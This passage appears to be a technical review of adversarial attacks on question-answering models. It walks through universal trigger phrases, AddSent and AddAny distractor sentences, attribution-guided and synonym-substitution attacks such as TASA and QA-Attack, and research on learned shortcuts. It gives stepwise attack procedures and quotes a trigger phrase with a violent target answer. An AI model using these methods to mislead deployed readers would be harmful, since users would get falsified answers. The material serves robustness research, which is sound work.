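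For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues built the phrases on BiDAF, a pre-BERT model, using 2,000 questions held out from the training data. They tested them on the development set and on three other models, and counted an attack as successful only when the model's answer matched the target exactly. For "why" questions, the target was "to kill american people", which never occurs in SQuAD, and the phrase was "why how ; known because : to kill american people". For "who" questions, the target was "donald trump".

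| Question type | Questions | BiDAF | QANet | Reader with ELMo vectors | Character-based reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |

BiDAF returned the target for nearly half of the "when" and "where" questions too. The phrases also worked on readers not used in the search, but unevenly. The "why" phrase worked better on the ELMo reader than on BiDAF, and the "who" phrase hardly worked on the ELMo reader.

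The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, which matches none of the results for the four models in the table. That figure may come from a different version of the phrase, since the paper's opening example puts a shorter one, "why how because to kill american people", at the end of the passage.

Success rates were substantially lower when Wallace and colleagues added only the target answer. Much of the effect therefore comes from words like "because" next to the target and from repeated question words. Wallace and colleagues conclude that SQuAD readers rely heavily on the words around a span and on the type of answer the question calls for. The original passage is still complete, so the right answer almost certainly stays the same. The weakness is that the added phrases are gibberish, which simple heuristics can easily detect, according to *Universal Adversarial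 Triggers* (2026). That paper looks for more natural phrases but tests them only on sentiment analysis.

### AddSent and AddAny

Jia and Liang's distractor attack of 2017, AddSent, produces a grammatical sentence tailored to each question. It doesn't use gradients or saliency scores. The question "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" shows the procedure:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. The attacker replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and swaps names and numbers for close neighbours in a space of word vectors. Here "Kubiak" becomes "Crowton", "Super" becomes "Champ" and "XXIV" becomes "XXV".
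2. Invent an answer of the same type as the right one, in this case the name "Jeff Dean".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "After Champ Bowl XXV, Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard sentences that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.
5. Add each surviving version to the end of the passage, run the reader, and keep the version that lowers its score the most.

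The average F1 of sixteen published readers fell from 75% to 36%.

AddAny, from the same paper, doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time, trying other common words and words from the question, and keeps whatever lowers the model's expected F1. Four models averaged 7% under this attack. AddAny has to run the model far more times than AddSent does and needs access to the model's output probabilities, but it doesn't need crowdworkers, because a string of unrelated words can't contradict the right answer.

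The Kubiak question shows why Jia and Liang diagnose overstability even though the model's answer changes. A model that distinguished Kubiak from Crowton, or the Super Bowl from the Champ Bowl, would give "Jeff Dean" a low score. A model that chooses the distractor scores it at least as highly as the real answer. Its score hardly changes when the meaning does, so a small advantage can put the distractor ahead.

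An oversensitive model, unlike an overstable one, should also fail on a faithful paraphrase, or when an added sentence has nothing in common with the question. The distinction matters when fixing a model, because training it to ignore small edits could make an overstable model worse. It would also learn to ignore the difference between "Super" and "Champ".

The diagnosis fits AddAny less well. Its ten words do not form a sentence that almost answers the question, so there is no small difference in meaning for the model to miss. Question words in the string could still mislead a model that matches words, but the model might also behave unpredictably on such text.

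Adding AddSent examples to the training data may not solve the problem either. Mudrakarta and colleagues repeat Jia and Liang's warning that a model may just learn to get around that particular attack.

### Using attributions to predict which attacks work

AddSent follows the same procedure for every model until its last step. Mudrakarta and colleagues instead began by finding which question words a given model used. They computed integrated gradients with an empty question as the baseline. They excluded questions about images if the model gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change in the answer to explain.

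Their test for overstability extends this from single questions to a whole dataset. They counted how often each word had one of the top attributions in its question, kept only the most frequent of these words, deleted all others from every question and measured accuracy again. On questions about images, the original accuracy was 61.1%. Keeping only the word "color" preserved more than half of it, but completely empty questions preserved 44.3% of it, so the word raised accuracy only from about 27% to a little over 30%. A system that answers questions about tables kept half its original accuracy with only five words and information about which columns matched the question.

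Empty phrases built from high-attribution words, which had fooled the image network, also worked on the table system. Mudrakarta and colleagues placed the phrases before or after each question and counted a question as wrong if any version made the system fail. Four phrases, including "in not a lot of words", lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two phrases built from low-attribution words, "please answer" and "do you know", lowered it only to 27.1%. More phrases give an attacker more chances, so the fairer comparison is with the first two high-attribution phrases alone, which lowered accuracy to 5.6%. The gap of more than 20 points shows that the attributions had identified words that influenced the system.

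They found a different kind of shortcut when they looked at which operations the system chose. For "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", it picked the first row of the table, which was correct only because the table was sorted by medals. Accuracy fell to 23% on tables with reordered rows.

The passage analysis covered 100 AddSent examples on QANet, a reading-comprehension model with an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD. Attacks tended to succeed when the distractor changed a word that the model had ignored. In the question about Kubiak, "Super" had a low attribution, and a distractor that replaced it with "Champ" still misled the model. Attacks tended to fail when the distractor lacked a word that the model relied on. In a question about where Victoria ranked in Australia, "Australia" had a high attribution, and a distractor about New Zealand did not change the model's answer.

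They then checked the pattern on 1,000 AddSent cases that the reader had answered correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded in 508 and failed in 492. They divided the cases by whether the distractor lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question.

| Question word with a high attribution | Cases (approximate) | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the distractor | 400 | 63% | 37% |
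| None missing | 600 | 40% | 60% |

The paper does not give the group sizes, but they can be calculated from the percentages and the total of 492 failures. An attack was about 1.6 times as likely to succeed when the distractor kept the important words. With groups of this size, a 23-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason for the difference is less certain. A distractor that keeps all the important words probably also shares more words with the question overall, which could make it more distracting whether or not the attributions were accurate. A useful control, which Mudrakarta and colleagues do not report, would divide the same cases by whether the distractor lacked a randomly chosen noun or adjective from the question. If this split predicted failure almost as well, word overlap would explain most of the result.

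They also give five examples of failed attacks that worked once repaired. The distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the reader on "Who was Count of Melfi", but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. This example is convincing because only one word changed. But three of the five repairs also moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning, and one of those three changed "2.5 billion" to "1.5 billion" instead of restoring a noun. The position may therefore have mattered as much as the wording.

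This advice also has a limit, because each question word restored to the distractor removes one of the differences that stop it from being a real answer. "Mayor of Melfi" is safe because a mayor isn't a count, but if "count" also had a high attribution, restoring it would produce a passage with two counts of Melfi and no single right answer.

### Rewriting the answer sentence

TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack) combines word replacement with a distractor sentence and needs no crowdworkers. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) based the attack on a test of what models use in the answer sentence, the one that contains the right answer. They altered this sentence in SQuAD passages but always kept the answer. In the table, "shared" words are those that also occur in the question, and the F1 scores are for BERT.

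| Change | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.2 |
| Only the answer sentence left of the passage | 91.1 |
| Shared names removed | 84.1 |
| Shared content words removed | 71.5 |
| Sentence reduced to the answer and shared content words | 86.4 |
| Sentence reduced to the answer and shared names | 72.3 |
| Sentence reduced to the answer and shared function words | 65.9 |

Content words here include nouns, verbs and adjectives, but not names. For the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", reducing the sentence to its shared content words leaves "Was located San Francisco". Such cuts lowered BERT's score by only 1.8 points on average. Cao and colleagues conclude that models can answer from the shared content words, regardless of word order and other context.

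The result for the reduced sentences shows that these keywords are nearly enough for BERT to find the answer. It doesn't show that BERT depends on them when it has the whole sentence, and other rows of the table suggest that it can often use other cues. It still scored 71.5 without the shared content words, and 65.9 when only the answer and a few function words remained. The cuts also make the task easier in one respect, because they remove words next to the answer that BERT might have included in its span by mistake. Cao and colleagues found that shuffling the keywords raised the score further, to 91.2, but this figure uses the best result from several random orders, so it overstates the effect of a typical shuffle.

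The attack has three stages. TASA first replaces pronouns in the passage with the names they refer to, so that each sentence can stand alone. It then weakens the real answer sentence by replacing keywords with synonyms from two dictionaries, so "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". The keywords are the content words, outside the answer, that the sentence shares with the question. TASA ranks them by their leave-one-out scores, masking each word instead of deleting it, and replaces the highest-ranked first. Beam search keeps the five versions that lower the reader's confidence the most. A separate model then rejects versions in which it judges the question no longer answerable, and a further filter removes those that are not fluent or differ too much in meaning from the original.

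In the last stage, TASA adds a distractor sentence made from the original answer sentence. Unlike the synonym stage, which replaces the keywords, this stage keeps them and changes the names and other nouns, as in "Charlie investigated". It also replaces the answer with a wrong one of the same type. The model then has to choose between the right answer in unfamiliar words and a wrong answer in the words of the question.

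Cao and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets with BERT-base and the larger SpanBERT. These are the F1 scores before and after:

| Dataset | BERT-base | SpanBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.2 → 50.9 | 94.0 → 65.5 |
| NewsQA | 65.6 → 53.5 | 73.8 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions | 79.3 → 55.3 | 83.1 → 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 → 39.1 | 81.6 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 65.4 → 54.2 | 74.4 → 70.0 |

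The attack had less effect on NewsQA and TriviaQA, where the passages are longer, so a few changed words and one extra sentence make up a smaller share of the text. The comparison is not exact, because the second score in each pair covers only the questions for which TASA could produce an altered passage. For BERT, these were 9,559 of 10,570 questions on SQuAD but 2,860 of 4,212 on NewsQA. Jia and Liang's AddSent examples lowered BERT's score on SQuAD to 64.6 and SpanBERT's to 79.8. Each stage of TASA also lowered BERT's SQuAD score on its own, to 67.7 with the synonyms and 70.9 with the distractor.

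Cao and colleagues asked people to check whether the original answer was still correct in 150 of the altered SQuAD passages. They judged the answer unchanged in 79.1% of the passages, give or take 4.7 points. In about a fifth of cases, a model that changed its answer may therefore not have made a mistake. If BERT had answered all of those questions correctly before the attack and got no credit for them afterwards, they would account for at most 21 of the 37 points it lost, leaving at least 16 points of real errors.

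The true number of spoiled passages is probably lower. The same people judged that the original answer still held in only 85.9% of the passages from T3, a rival attack that adds a sentence without changing the original text. Some of the other 14% must be due to distractors that people found confusing, or to their own mistakes, and the same would apply to TASA.

Cao and colleagues also tested how much the saliency ranking adds to TASA. When they replaced the keywords in random order, BERT's F1 was 52.3, against 50.9 with the ranking, a difference of about 1.5 points out of a total loss of 37. However, the test varied only the order of the keywords. Both versions used the same list, which TASA finds by comparing the passage with the question, not by saliency. Since the search usually has only a few keywords to go through, it may reach most of them in either order. The result is therefore weak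 evidence about attacks that use saliency to pick a handful of words out of a whole passage.

### Combining two rankings

QA-Attack, from *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), searches the entire passage for words to replace and gives each word two scores. The first is a leave-one-out score, which measures how the log-probability of the answer changes when the word is removed. The second is the attention the word receives in a T5 model trained for question answering, averaged over all layers. QA-Attack normalises the two scores, adds them and selects the five words with the highest totals. It then masks each of these words and uses BERT to predict two words that would fit the gap. Among the resulting passages that change the reading-comprehension model's answer, it keeps the one with the largest effect on that model's output. An attacker could replace either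 score with LIME weights or any other saliency score without changing the rest of the method.

The attention scores come from T5 even when the target is a different reader, such as BERT. In that case, only the removal score, which is the other half of the ranking, reflects the reader under attack.

The 2024 preprint covers SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, NewsQA, NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The 2025 journal version, by Li, Ni and colleagues, adds a medical and a financial dataset. On SQuAD 1.1, the reported F1 fell from 88.5 to 6.4 for BERT and from 88.9 to 4.7 for T5. On questions that needed more than a yes or no, T5's F1 fell to 8.8 on the medical dataset and 8.6 on the financial one.

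Some of these numbers cannot be right under the usual definitions. An answer that matches exactly gets the maximum F1, so average F1 can never be lower than the exact-match score. For BERT on SQuAD 1.1, however, Li, Ni and colleagues report an F1 of 6.4 and an exact match of 13.3, and many other rows have the same problem. Their results for TASA also differ widely from those of Cao and colleagues, who developed that attack. For BERT on SQuAD under TASA, Li, Ni and colleagues report an F1 of 15.3, while Cao and colleagues measured 50.9. The set-ups may differ, but a gap this large makes it hard to compare the two attacks or to trust the reported size of QA-Attack's effect.

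They also did not ask people to check whether the right answer was still correct after the changes. They argue that attacks on question answering do not focus on what people notice, and that earlier studies also did without human evaluation. They rely on automatic measures of similarity, grammar and fluency. But a similarity measure can miss a single changed fact, and the method for choosing replacements makes such changes likely. A language model fills a gap with words that fit the sentence, and a different name often fits as well as a synonym.

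In one of the preprint's examples, the question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?", and the passage says that the duchy became a strong principality under Richard I of Normandy. QA-Attack changes "Richard I" to "William I", and the reader's answer changes from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". Li, Ni and colleagues present this as a successful attack. But the reader's original answer was doubtful, since the passage says only that the Normans formed the duchy by treaty with the French crown, and the altered passage best supports the new answer. If such cases count as successes, the attack's success rate partly measures how well the reader follows the text.

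Li, Ni and colleagues found that ranking words by the combined score worked better than using attention or removal alone, on both SQuAD and BoolQ and for every number of replaced words they tried. Putting more weight on attention weakened the attack only slightly, while putting more weight on removal weakened it much more. The removal score was therefore the less useful of the two, even though it measures the model's behaviour directly. They did not run the most informative comparison, which would be to replace five randomly chosen words with the same kind of substitutes. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the damage comes from choosing the right words and how much from replacing any five words with others that may change the facts.

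## The view that a successful attack exposes a learned shortcut

If a reader keeps its answer after an attacker has removed most of the text, a natural conclusion is that it never needed most of the text. The argument from there to a learned shortcut has four steps:

1. The edited input lacks information that a person would need to justify the answer.
2. The reader gives the answer anyway.
3. Something else in the input must therefore lead the reader to it.
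4. That something is a cue that accompanied right answers in the training data without being a reason for them.

Sachdeva and colleagues make this argument about both of their passage attacks, but more confidently about top-K. They write that a model given only a sub-span of the passage "may" keep its answer because of spurious correlations. For top-K, which leaves ungrammatical text, they write that a correct answer "would be" due to such correlations. The stronger claim assumes that ungrammatical text cannot justify an answer. That is doubtful, because Sugawara and colleagues judged the SQuAD questions they sampled to be solvable without function words.

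The argument for distractors is that the passage still supports the original answer, so a model that changes its answer must have relied on something other than the evidence, such as the shared keywords that TASA and the attacks by Mudrakarta and colleagues preserve.

Step 4 also has support that does not depend on attacks. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) say that models easily solve tasks meant to require advanced understanding because of unintended correlations in the data.

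### When a single word should tell the model nothing

A more ambitious version of the argument avoids judging each leftover text separately. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, the condition for a clean dataset is

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i

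where xᵢ means that word i is present. "Amazing" does occur more often in positive film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, a model that changes its prediction because of one isolated word has learned how people happened to write the dataset.

One experiment tested whether models rely on correlations between single words and labels, using an input even shorter than most reduced questions. The models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the test, one sentence slot held a single word and the other was empty. Models gave a label a higher probability when the word correlated strongly with that label in the training data than when it did not. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the difference was 14.7 percentage points for "entailment",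 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". On the smaller RTE dataset, it was 2.2 points for "entailment".

This is better evidence for a shortcut than a surviving answer, because both groups of inputs were equally unnatural and the difference between them followed the statistics of the training data. Part of that difference may still come from what the words mean. "Nobody" suggests a contradiction in many contexts, and a model could have learned that before it saw SNLI.

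The definition is harder to apply to extractive question answering because the model chooses among spans that differ from passage to passage, whereas a classifier has the same few labels for every input. The cue that Sachdeva and colleagues suspect is overlap between the question and the passage. A rule about single words doesn't cover this cue, because overlap is a relation between two texts. A top-K passage also contains several words, which together can still support the answer.

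### How spurious correlations get into a dataset

Gardner and colleagues model the people who create a dataset as biased filters. Suppose that a writer thinks of an example containing "amazing" with a negative label, and discards it with probability r because it feels odd. If the word was originally balanced between the labels, the share of its remaining examples with a positive label is

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

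With r = 0.2 this is about 0.556. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5, and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. To measure it, they use the statistic

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of examples with the word. A share of 0.556 gives a z of 1.1 in 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and 11 in 10,000 examples, which could not.

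Spurious correlations can also arise without biased writers. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) start from words that are equally common in two classes and ask how many will look unbalanced by accident. They call a word spurious if the logarithm of its frequency in one class exceeds that in the other by more than a threshold γ. The expected number of such words is at least

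V × (1 − Φ(γ / σ)), where σ² = (1/D) × (1/p − 1)

V is the number of uninformative words in the vocabulary, p is an upper limit on each one's frequency, and D is the size of the dataset in words. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 1 − Φ(γ / σ) is the chance that a normally distributed error exceeds γ. Rare words make σ larger because a few accidental occurrences change their estimated frequency a lot.

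In an invented example, a million-word dataset contains 10,000 uninformative words that each make up one in 25,000 of its words. A word counts as spurious if it looks at least 1.5 times as frequent in one class, so γ = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Then σ is 0.158, γ / σ is 2.56, and the formula gives about 52 spurious words. The bound is loose, because for two classes of equal size the variance in the proof is four times σ², which would give about 1,000.

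With ten times as much text, fewer than one of these words would remain spurious by either calculation. More data therefore removes accidental correlations, but not the ones that biased writers create. A larger dataset also brings in new rare words, however, so it will usually contain some new accidental correlations.

These counts describe the dataset. To connect them to attacks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that adding a spurious word to an input, or replacing another word with it, raises the model's score for the associated class by at least γ. If "definitely" happened to be more common than "certainly" in positive reviews, an attacker could then raise the positive score by replacing "certainly" with "definitely". The assumption holds by construction for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up these log-frequencies.

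For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. On Yelp reviews, near-synonym replacements lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. This shows that the chosen replacements reduced accuracy, but not that the words responsible were unbalanced across labels in the training data.

They also suggest that spurious words explain why the distractors of Jia and Liang work. This explanation seems to fit AddSent poorly, because each AddSent sentence works by resembling one particular question, while a word that merely correlates with a class should mislead a model whatever the question is. The universal phrases of Wallace and colleagues fit the theory better, because one phrase misled models across many passages.

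### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers can test step 4 more directly by changing a correlation in the training set and seeing whether the reader changes with it. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, did this with the position of the answer. From the 87,599 training questions of SQuAD, they kept the 28,263 whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. They trained three readers on this subset and, as a control, on a random sample of the same size. All were then tested on the ordinary SQuAD development set, with these F1 scores:

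| Reader | Full training set | Random sample | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.5 | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 88.6 | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 88.3 | 45.3 |

Having less data lowered BERT's score by under 4 points, and the skew in the data lowered it by about 48 more. Almost all of the loss came from answers in later sentences, where BERT scored 12.1, compared with 85.8 on answers in the first sentence. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages, which breaks the link between position and answer, brought its overall score back to 81.9.

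Ko and colleagues also found a way to keep the skewed passages intact. During training they combined the reader's probability pᵢ for each position with a fixed estimate bᵢ of how often answers occur there:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g(X) × log bᵢ)

The function g(X) is a learned weight that depends on the input. Because the fixed estimate already favors the first sentence, the reader gains little by learning to favor it too. At test time the reader uses only its own prediction, pᵢ. BERT's score rose to 81.6 overall and 79.8 on answers in later sentences. The biased questions therefore contained enough information to learn the task, and BERT had failed to learn it because position was an easier way to fit the data.

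In the same experiment, BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was not. A preference for the first sentence is easy to create, but a model trained normally on SQuAD shows no sign of it by this measure, so it is unlikely to explain why attacks on such models succeed.

Word matching and type matching are closer to what critics of these models suspect. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of thousands of SQuAD items, one that could be solved with a shortcut and one that required recognising a paraphrase. For "When did Luther graduate?", the harder passage contains both 1501, when Luther entered the University of Erfurt, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, so a model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The easier passage leaves out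 the sentence with 1501, so a model can answer by returning the only date.

In a second dataset, the easier version contains both an answer sentence that shares most of its words with the question and a paraphrase of that sentence, while the harder version contains only the paraphrase. The paraphrases came from machine translation into German, Chinese and back to English. In a manual check of 80 questions, 76 had a correct answer in the passage, and 30 of the 36 answerable harder questions needed the paraphrase.

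Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT on sets in which 0% to 90% of the questions were easier versions. When trained only on harder questions about dates, people and places, BiDAF reached an F1 of 69 on harder test questions. With 90% easier versions, it reached 55. When the share of easier versions exceeded 70%, BiDAF no longer made the connection in the Luther example and relied only on the fact that "when" asks for a date. BERT's scores on harder questions also fell, while its scores on easier ones stayed fairly steady.

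Part of the fall may come from having fewer training questions that require recognising a paraphrase, rather than from the shortcut. The first dataset has 6,306 training items, so at 90% only about 630 of them require it. Training on those 630 questions alone would help separate the two explanations, since a score above 55 would mean that the added easy questions had lowered the score.

Their other measurements explain why a model might learn the shortcut first. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90 on the easier date, person and place questions, and 350 on the harder ones. To reach 91, it needed 96 units of its last hidden layer for the easier questions and 384 for the harder ones. When the training data mixed the two kinds, scores on the easier questions rose first. Once a model can answer 90% of the training set with a shortcut, the few remaining errors provide little training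 signal for learning anything else.

### Which shortcut a reader learns first

Real datasets usually contain several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, built training sets in which three shortcuts always worked: the answer was in the first sentence, that sentence shared the longest run of words with the question, and the answer was the only name or other entity of the right type. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but different pretraining, on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked.

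On SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models scored highest when the position shortcut was the one that worked. They also scored higher when word matching or type matching worked than when none of the three shortcuts did, so they had not learned position alone.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues trained models on growing portions of a dataset and added up how badly each model predicted the next portion:

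L = Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

A small total L, measured in bits, means that the model learned the pattern quickly. On Natural Questions, BERT learned position most easily, needing 6.3 thousand bits when only position worked, compared with 11.8 when only type matching worked and 12.2 when only word matching worked. On SQuAD, however, RoBERTa learned word matching more easily than position, needing 3.7 thousand bits compared with 4.2.

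They also varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails. Once that share reached 70% for the position shortcut, BERT did equally well on questions the shortcut could solve and questions it couldn't. For word matching and type matching, BERT did better on the questions the shortcut could solve at almost every share. They conclude that rebalancing the data is not enough to prevent these two shortcuts.

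The gap in scores may also arise because these questions are easier for any reader. Even for someone who reads every word, a sentence that closely resembles the question is easier to find, and a "who" question is easier to answer when the passage mentions only one person. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that a model relies on word or type matching than that it relies on position. This weakens the argument from attacks, because word and type matching best explain why a model keeps its answer when only five words of the passage remain.

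### Newer models

The closest recent successor to the first-sentence experiment concerns retrievers, which find relevant documents but do not extract answers. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight pretrained models on about 41,000 queries each, with the relevant text always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly across positions. All eight came to favour the position their training data favoured. They measured position sensitivity as 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across positions. On a benchmark built from SQuAD, this was 0.28 for a BERT retriever trained on beginnings, 0.53 for one trained on endings and 0.14 for one trained on the even mixture.

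Planted cues also affect larger language models, though less predictably. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. In one task the models answered questions about a passage, and the pattern could be an irrelevant date in every correct answer. When the pattern was instead a preferred response that was always "no answer", accuracy fell sharply at 90%. In several other set-ups accuracy barely changed, and in some it rose slightly. A model therefore does not always learn to depend on a strong correlation in its training data.

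Accuracy alone can also fail to show that a model relies on a shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was C 75% of the time. Validation accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model.

Some current models may be largely free of position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) covers models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. The bias was pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters, while models that reason at length before answering showed almost none.

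### From one attack to a cause

These experiments show that readers can learn shortcuts from skewed data, but not that a particular attack succeeded because of one. In the invented regatta example, a reader that still answered "Ortiz" after the top-K attack could have matched "took" and "cup" with the question, looked for any name to answer "who", or picked the best of the few spans available. All three would produce the same answer, so the attacker cannot tell which one the reader used.

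A successful attack also does not show where the cue came from. Before Yu and colleagues trained any retrievers, their encoder models already had a slight bias towards early text and their decoder models towards late text. Shinoda and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa the same biased questions, and RoBERTa did better where none of the three shortcuts worked, which suggests an effect of pretraining.

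In a related theoretical result, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that the best correction for shortcuts averages a model's predictions over edited inputs, with weights that depend on the training distribution. In general, nobody can recover those weights from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone, and an attacker with one model and one passage has even less information.

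An attack's outcome can also change while the correlations in the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues' uncertainty training roughly doubled the length of DrQA's reduced questions, even though the ordinary SQuAD questions in its training set had not changed.

To connect an attack to a learned shortcut, researchers would have to vary the correlation in training and measure the attack's success rate each time. Ko, Lai, Shinoda and their colleagues varied the correlation but tested their models on questions and passages that no saliency-guided attack had altered. Researchers could run the full experiment with Lai and colleagues' paired questions by training a series of models with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% easier versions, then running the same top-K attack with the same K on each. The models should be able to abstain, and the comparison should include only test questions that every model answers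 correctly from the full passage. A control attack would keep the answer and randomly chosen words.

Suppose the top-K attack succeeded on 40% of questions for the reader trained without easier versions and on 80% for the reader trained with the most, while the control attack's success rate stayed level. That would be good evidence that the top-K attack exploits a cue learned from the data. If both attacks succeeded more often as the share of easier versions rose, the readers might just have become more likely to answer from fragments. If the top-K attack succeeded equally often at every share, the planted shortcut could not explain its success.

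A second test could show which cue a model follows. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a suitable design on reasoning tasks. A planted signal agrees with the answer throughout training, then disagrees with it at test time, and the test score is how often the model's prediction matches the signal. For a reading-comprehension model, the signal could be word overlap with the question, with the matching words placed around a wrong answer in an otherwise normal passage. A model that had learned to match words would then choose that wrong answer, whereas a model that was generally confused should spread its errors over many spans.

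## The view that these attacks show undefined behaviour on unnatural text

A model trained on SQuAD produces an output for any string, but training has shaped its outputs only on text like SQuAD's. The question "did" and passages like "1950 Ortiz Novak took cup" are out of distribution, meaning that the model met nothing of their kind in training, so its answers on them may be accidents of the network's weights. Such accidents would not be evidence of a shortcut, which is a rule that the model also follows on ordinary text.

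The attacker's search makes such accidents easy to find. An eleven-word question contains 55 pairs of words. If each pair independently had a one-in-four chance of preserving the answer, the probability that none did would be less than one in a million. The chances are not really independent, since some questions are harder to shorten than others. But if a model behaved haphazardly on fragments, an attacker who could test many of them would still find plenty of two-word questions that kept its answer, even if none of the fragments meant anything.

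### Confidence without evidence

Feng and colleagues take this view of their own results, attributing the one- and two-word questions mainly to the models' poor estimates of their own uncertainty rather than to dataset biases. They compare these shortened questions to "rubbish examples", a term from image research for inputs, such as pure noise, that a person would not assign to any class but a model may label with high confidence.

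Training by maximum likelihood, the standard method, helps explain the confidence. For the start of a span, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the reader gives to the correct position. This loss falls from 0.25 at p = 0.78 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, so training keeps pushing the reader to be more certain of correct answers. Training with the same loss can also make the reader uncertain, but only if the examples are ambiguous. If the training set contained the question "did" hundreds of times, with a different kind of answer each time, the reader would get the lowest loss by spreading its probability over many spans. SQuAD has no such examples, so training does not penalise confidence about "did".

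Networks can also grow overconfident late in training without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by running input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The early versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped. The researchers also considered a common fix for overconfidence, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant so that its overall confidence matches its accuracy. This fix does not specifically lower confidence on the reduced questions. It also cannot change which span scores highest, so any fragment that preserved the answer before the fix would still preserve it afterwards.

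Image classifiers can also be confident on inputs that people find meaningless. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stayed confident when 95% of the image was masked and people could not make out anything in the rest. But they also report that the border pixels of images in ImageNet, a larger dataset, are enough on their own to train and test a classifier, so those pixels must carry information about the labels. A fragment that means nothing to people can still contain a cue that the model learned from its data, which would make it a shortcut.

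Whether text is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training, not on whether people can read it. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in SQuAD 1.1 with its part of speech and an ID number, so that a name became something like "noun27". The resulting text is hard for people to read, but it was in-distribution for a BERT model trained on it, which reached an F1 of 61.2.

### The answer a reader falls back on

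A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 has to return some span of the passage even if every word of the question is deleted. That span is its default, perhaps the most prominent name or date. If the model's original answer was also its default, the answer can stay the same however many words are deleted from the question, even if the remaining words contain no cue to it.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well a reader can do with only one of its two inputs. For a passage-only version of SQuAD, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. For a question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the answers to all its questions among them, because the reader still needed spans to choose from. These are the results for QANet:

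| Information available | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Passage only | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| Question only | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Their description suggests they trained a separate model on each corrupted version. If so, the passage-only score measures how well a model can learn to answer from the passage alone. Sugawara and colleagues' score of 12.0 for a normally trained BERT given an empty question is closer to a true default, and it is similar to the passage-only score.

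Default answers explain little of input reduction, because a model has only one per passage, while SQuAD has several questions per passage, usually with different answers. If QANet's default matched the right answer to 10.9% of questions, and the full model was right on 70.7%, then at most about 15% of its right answers could have been defaults. For the rest, the words left in the question, however odd, must have influenced the choice.

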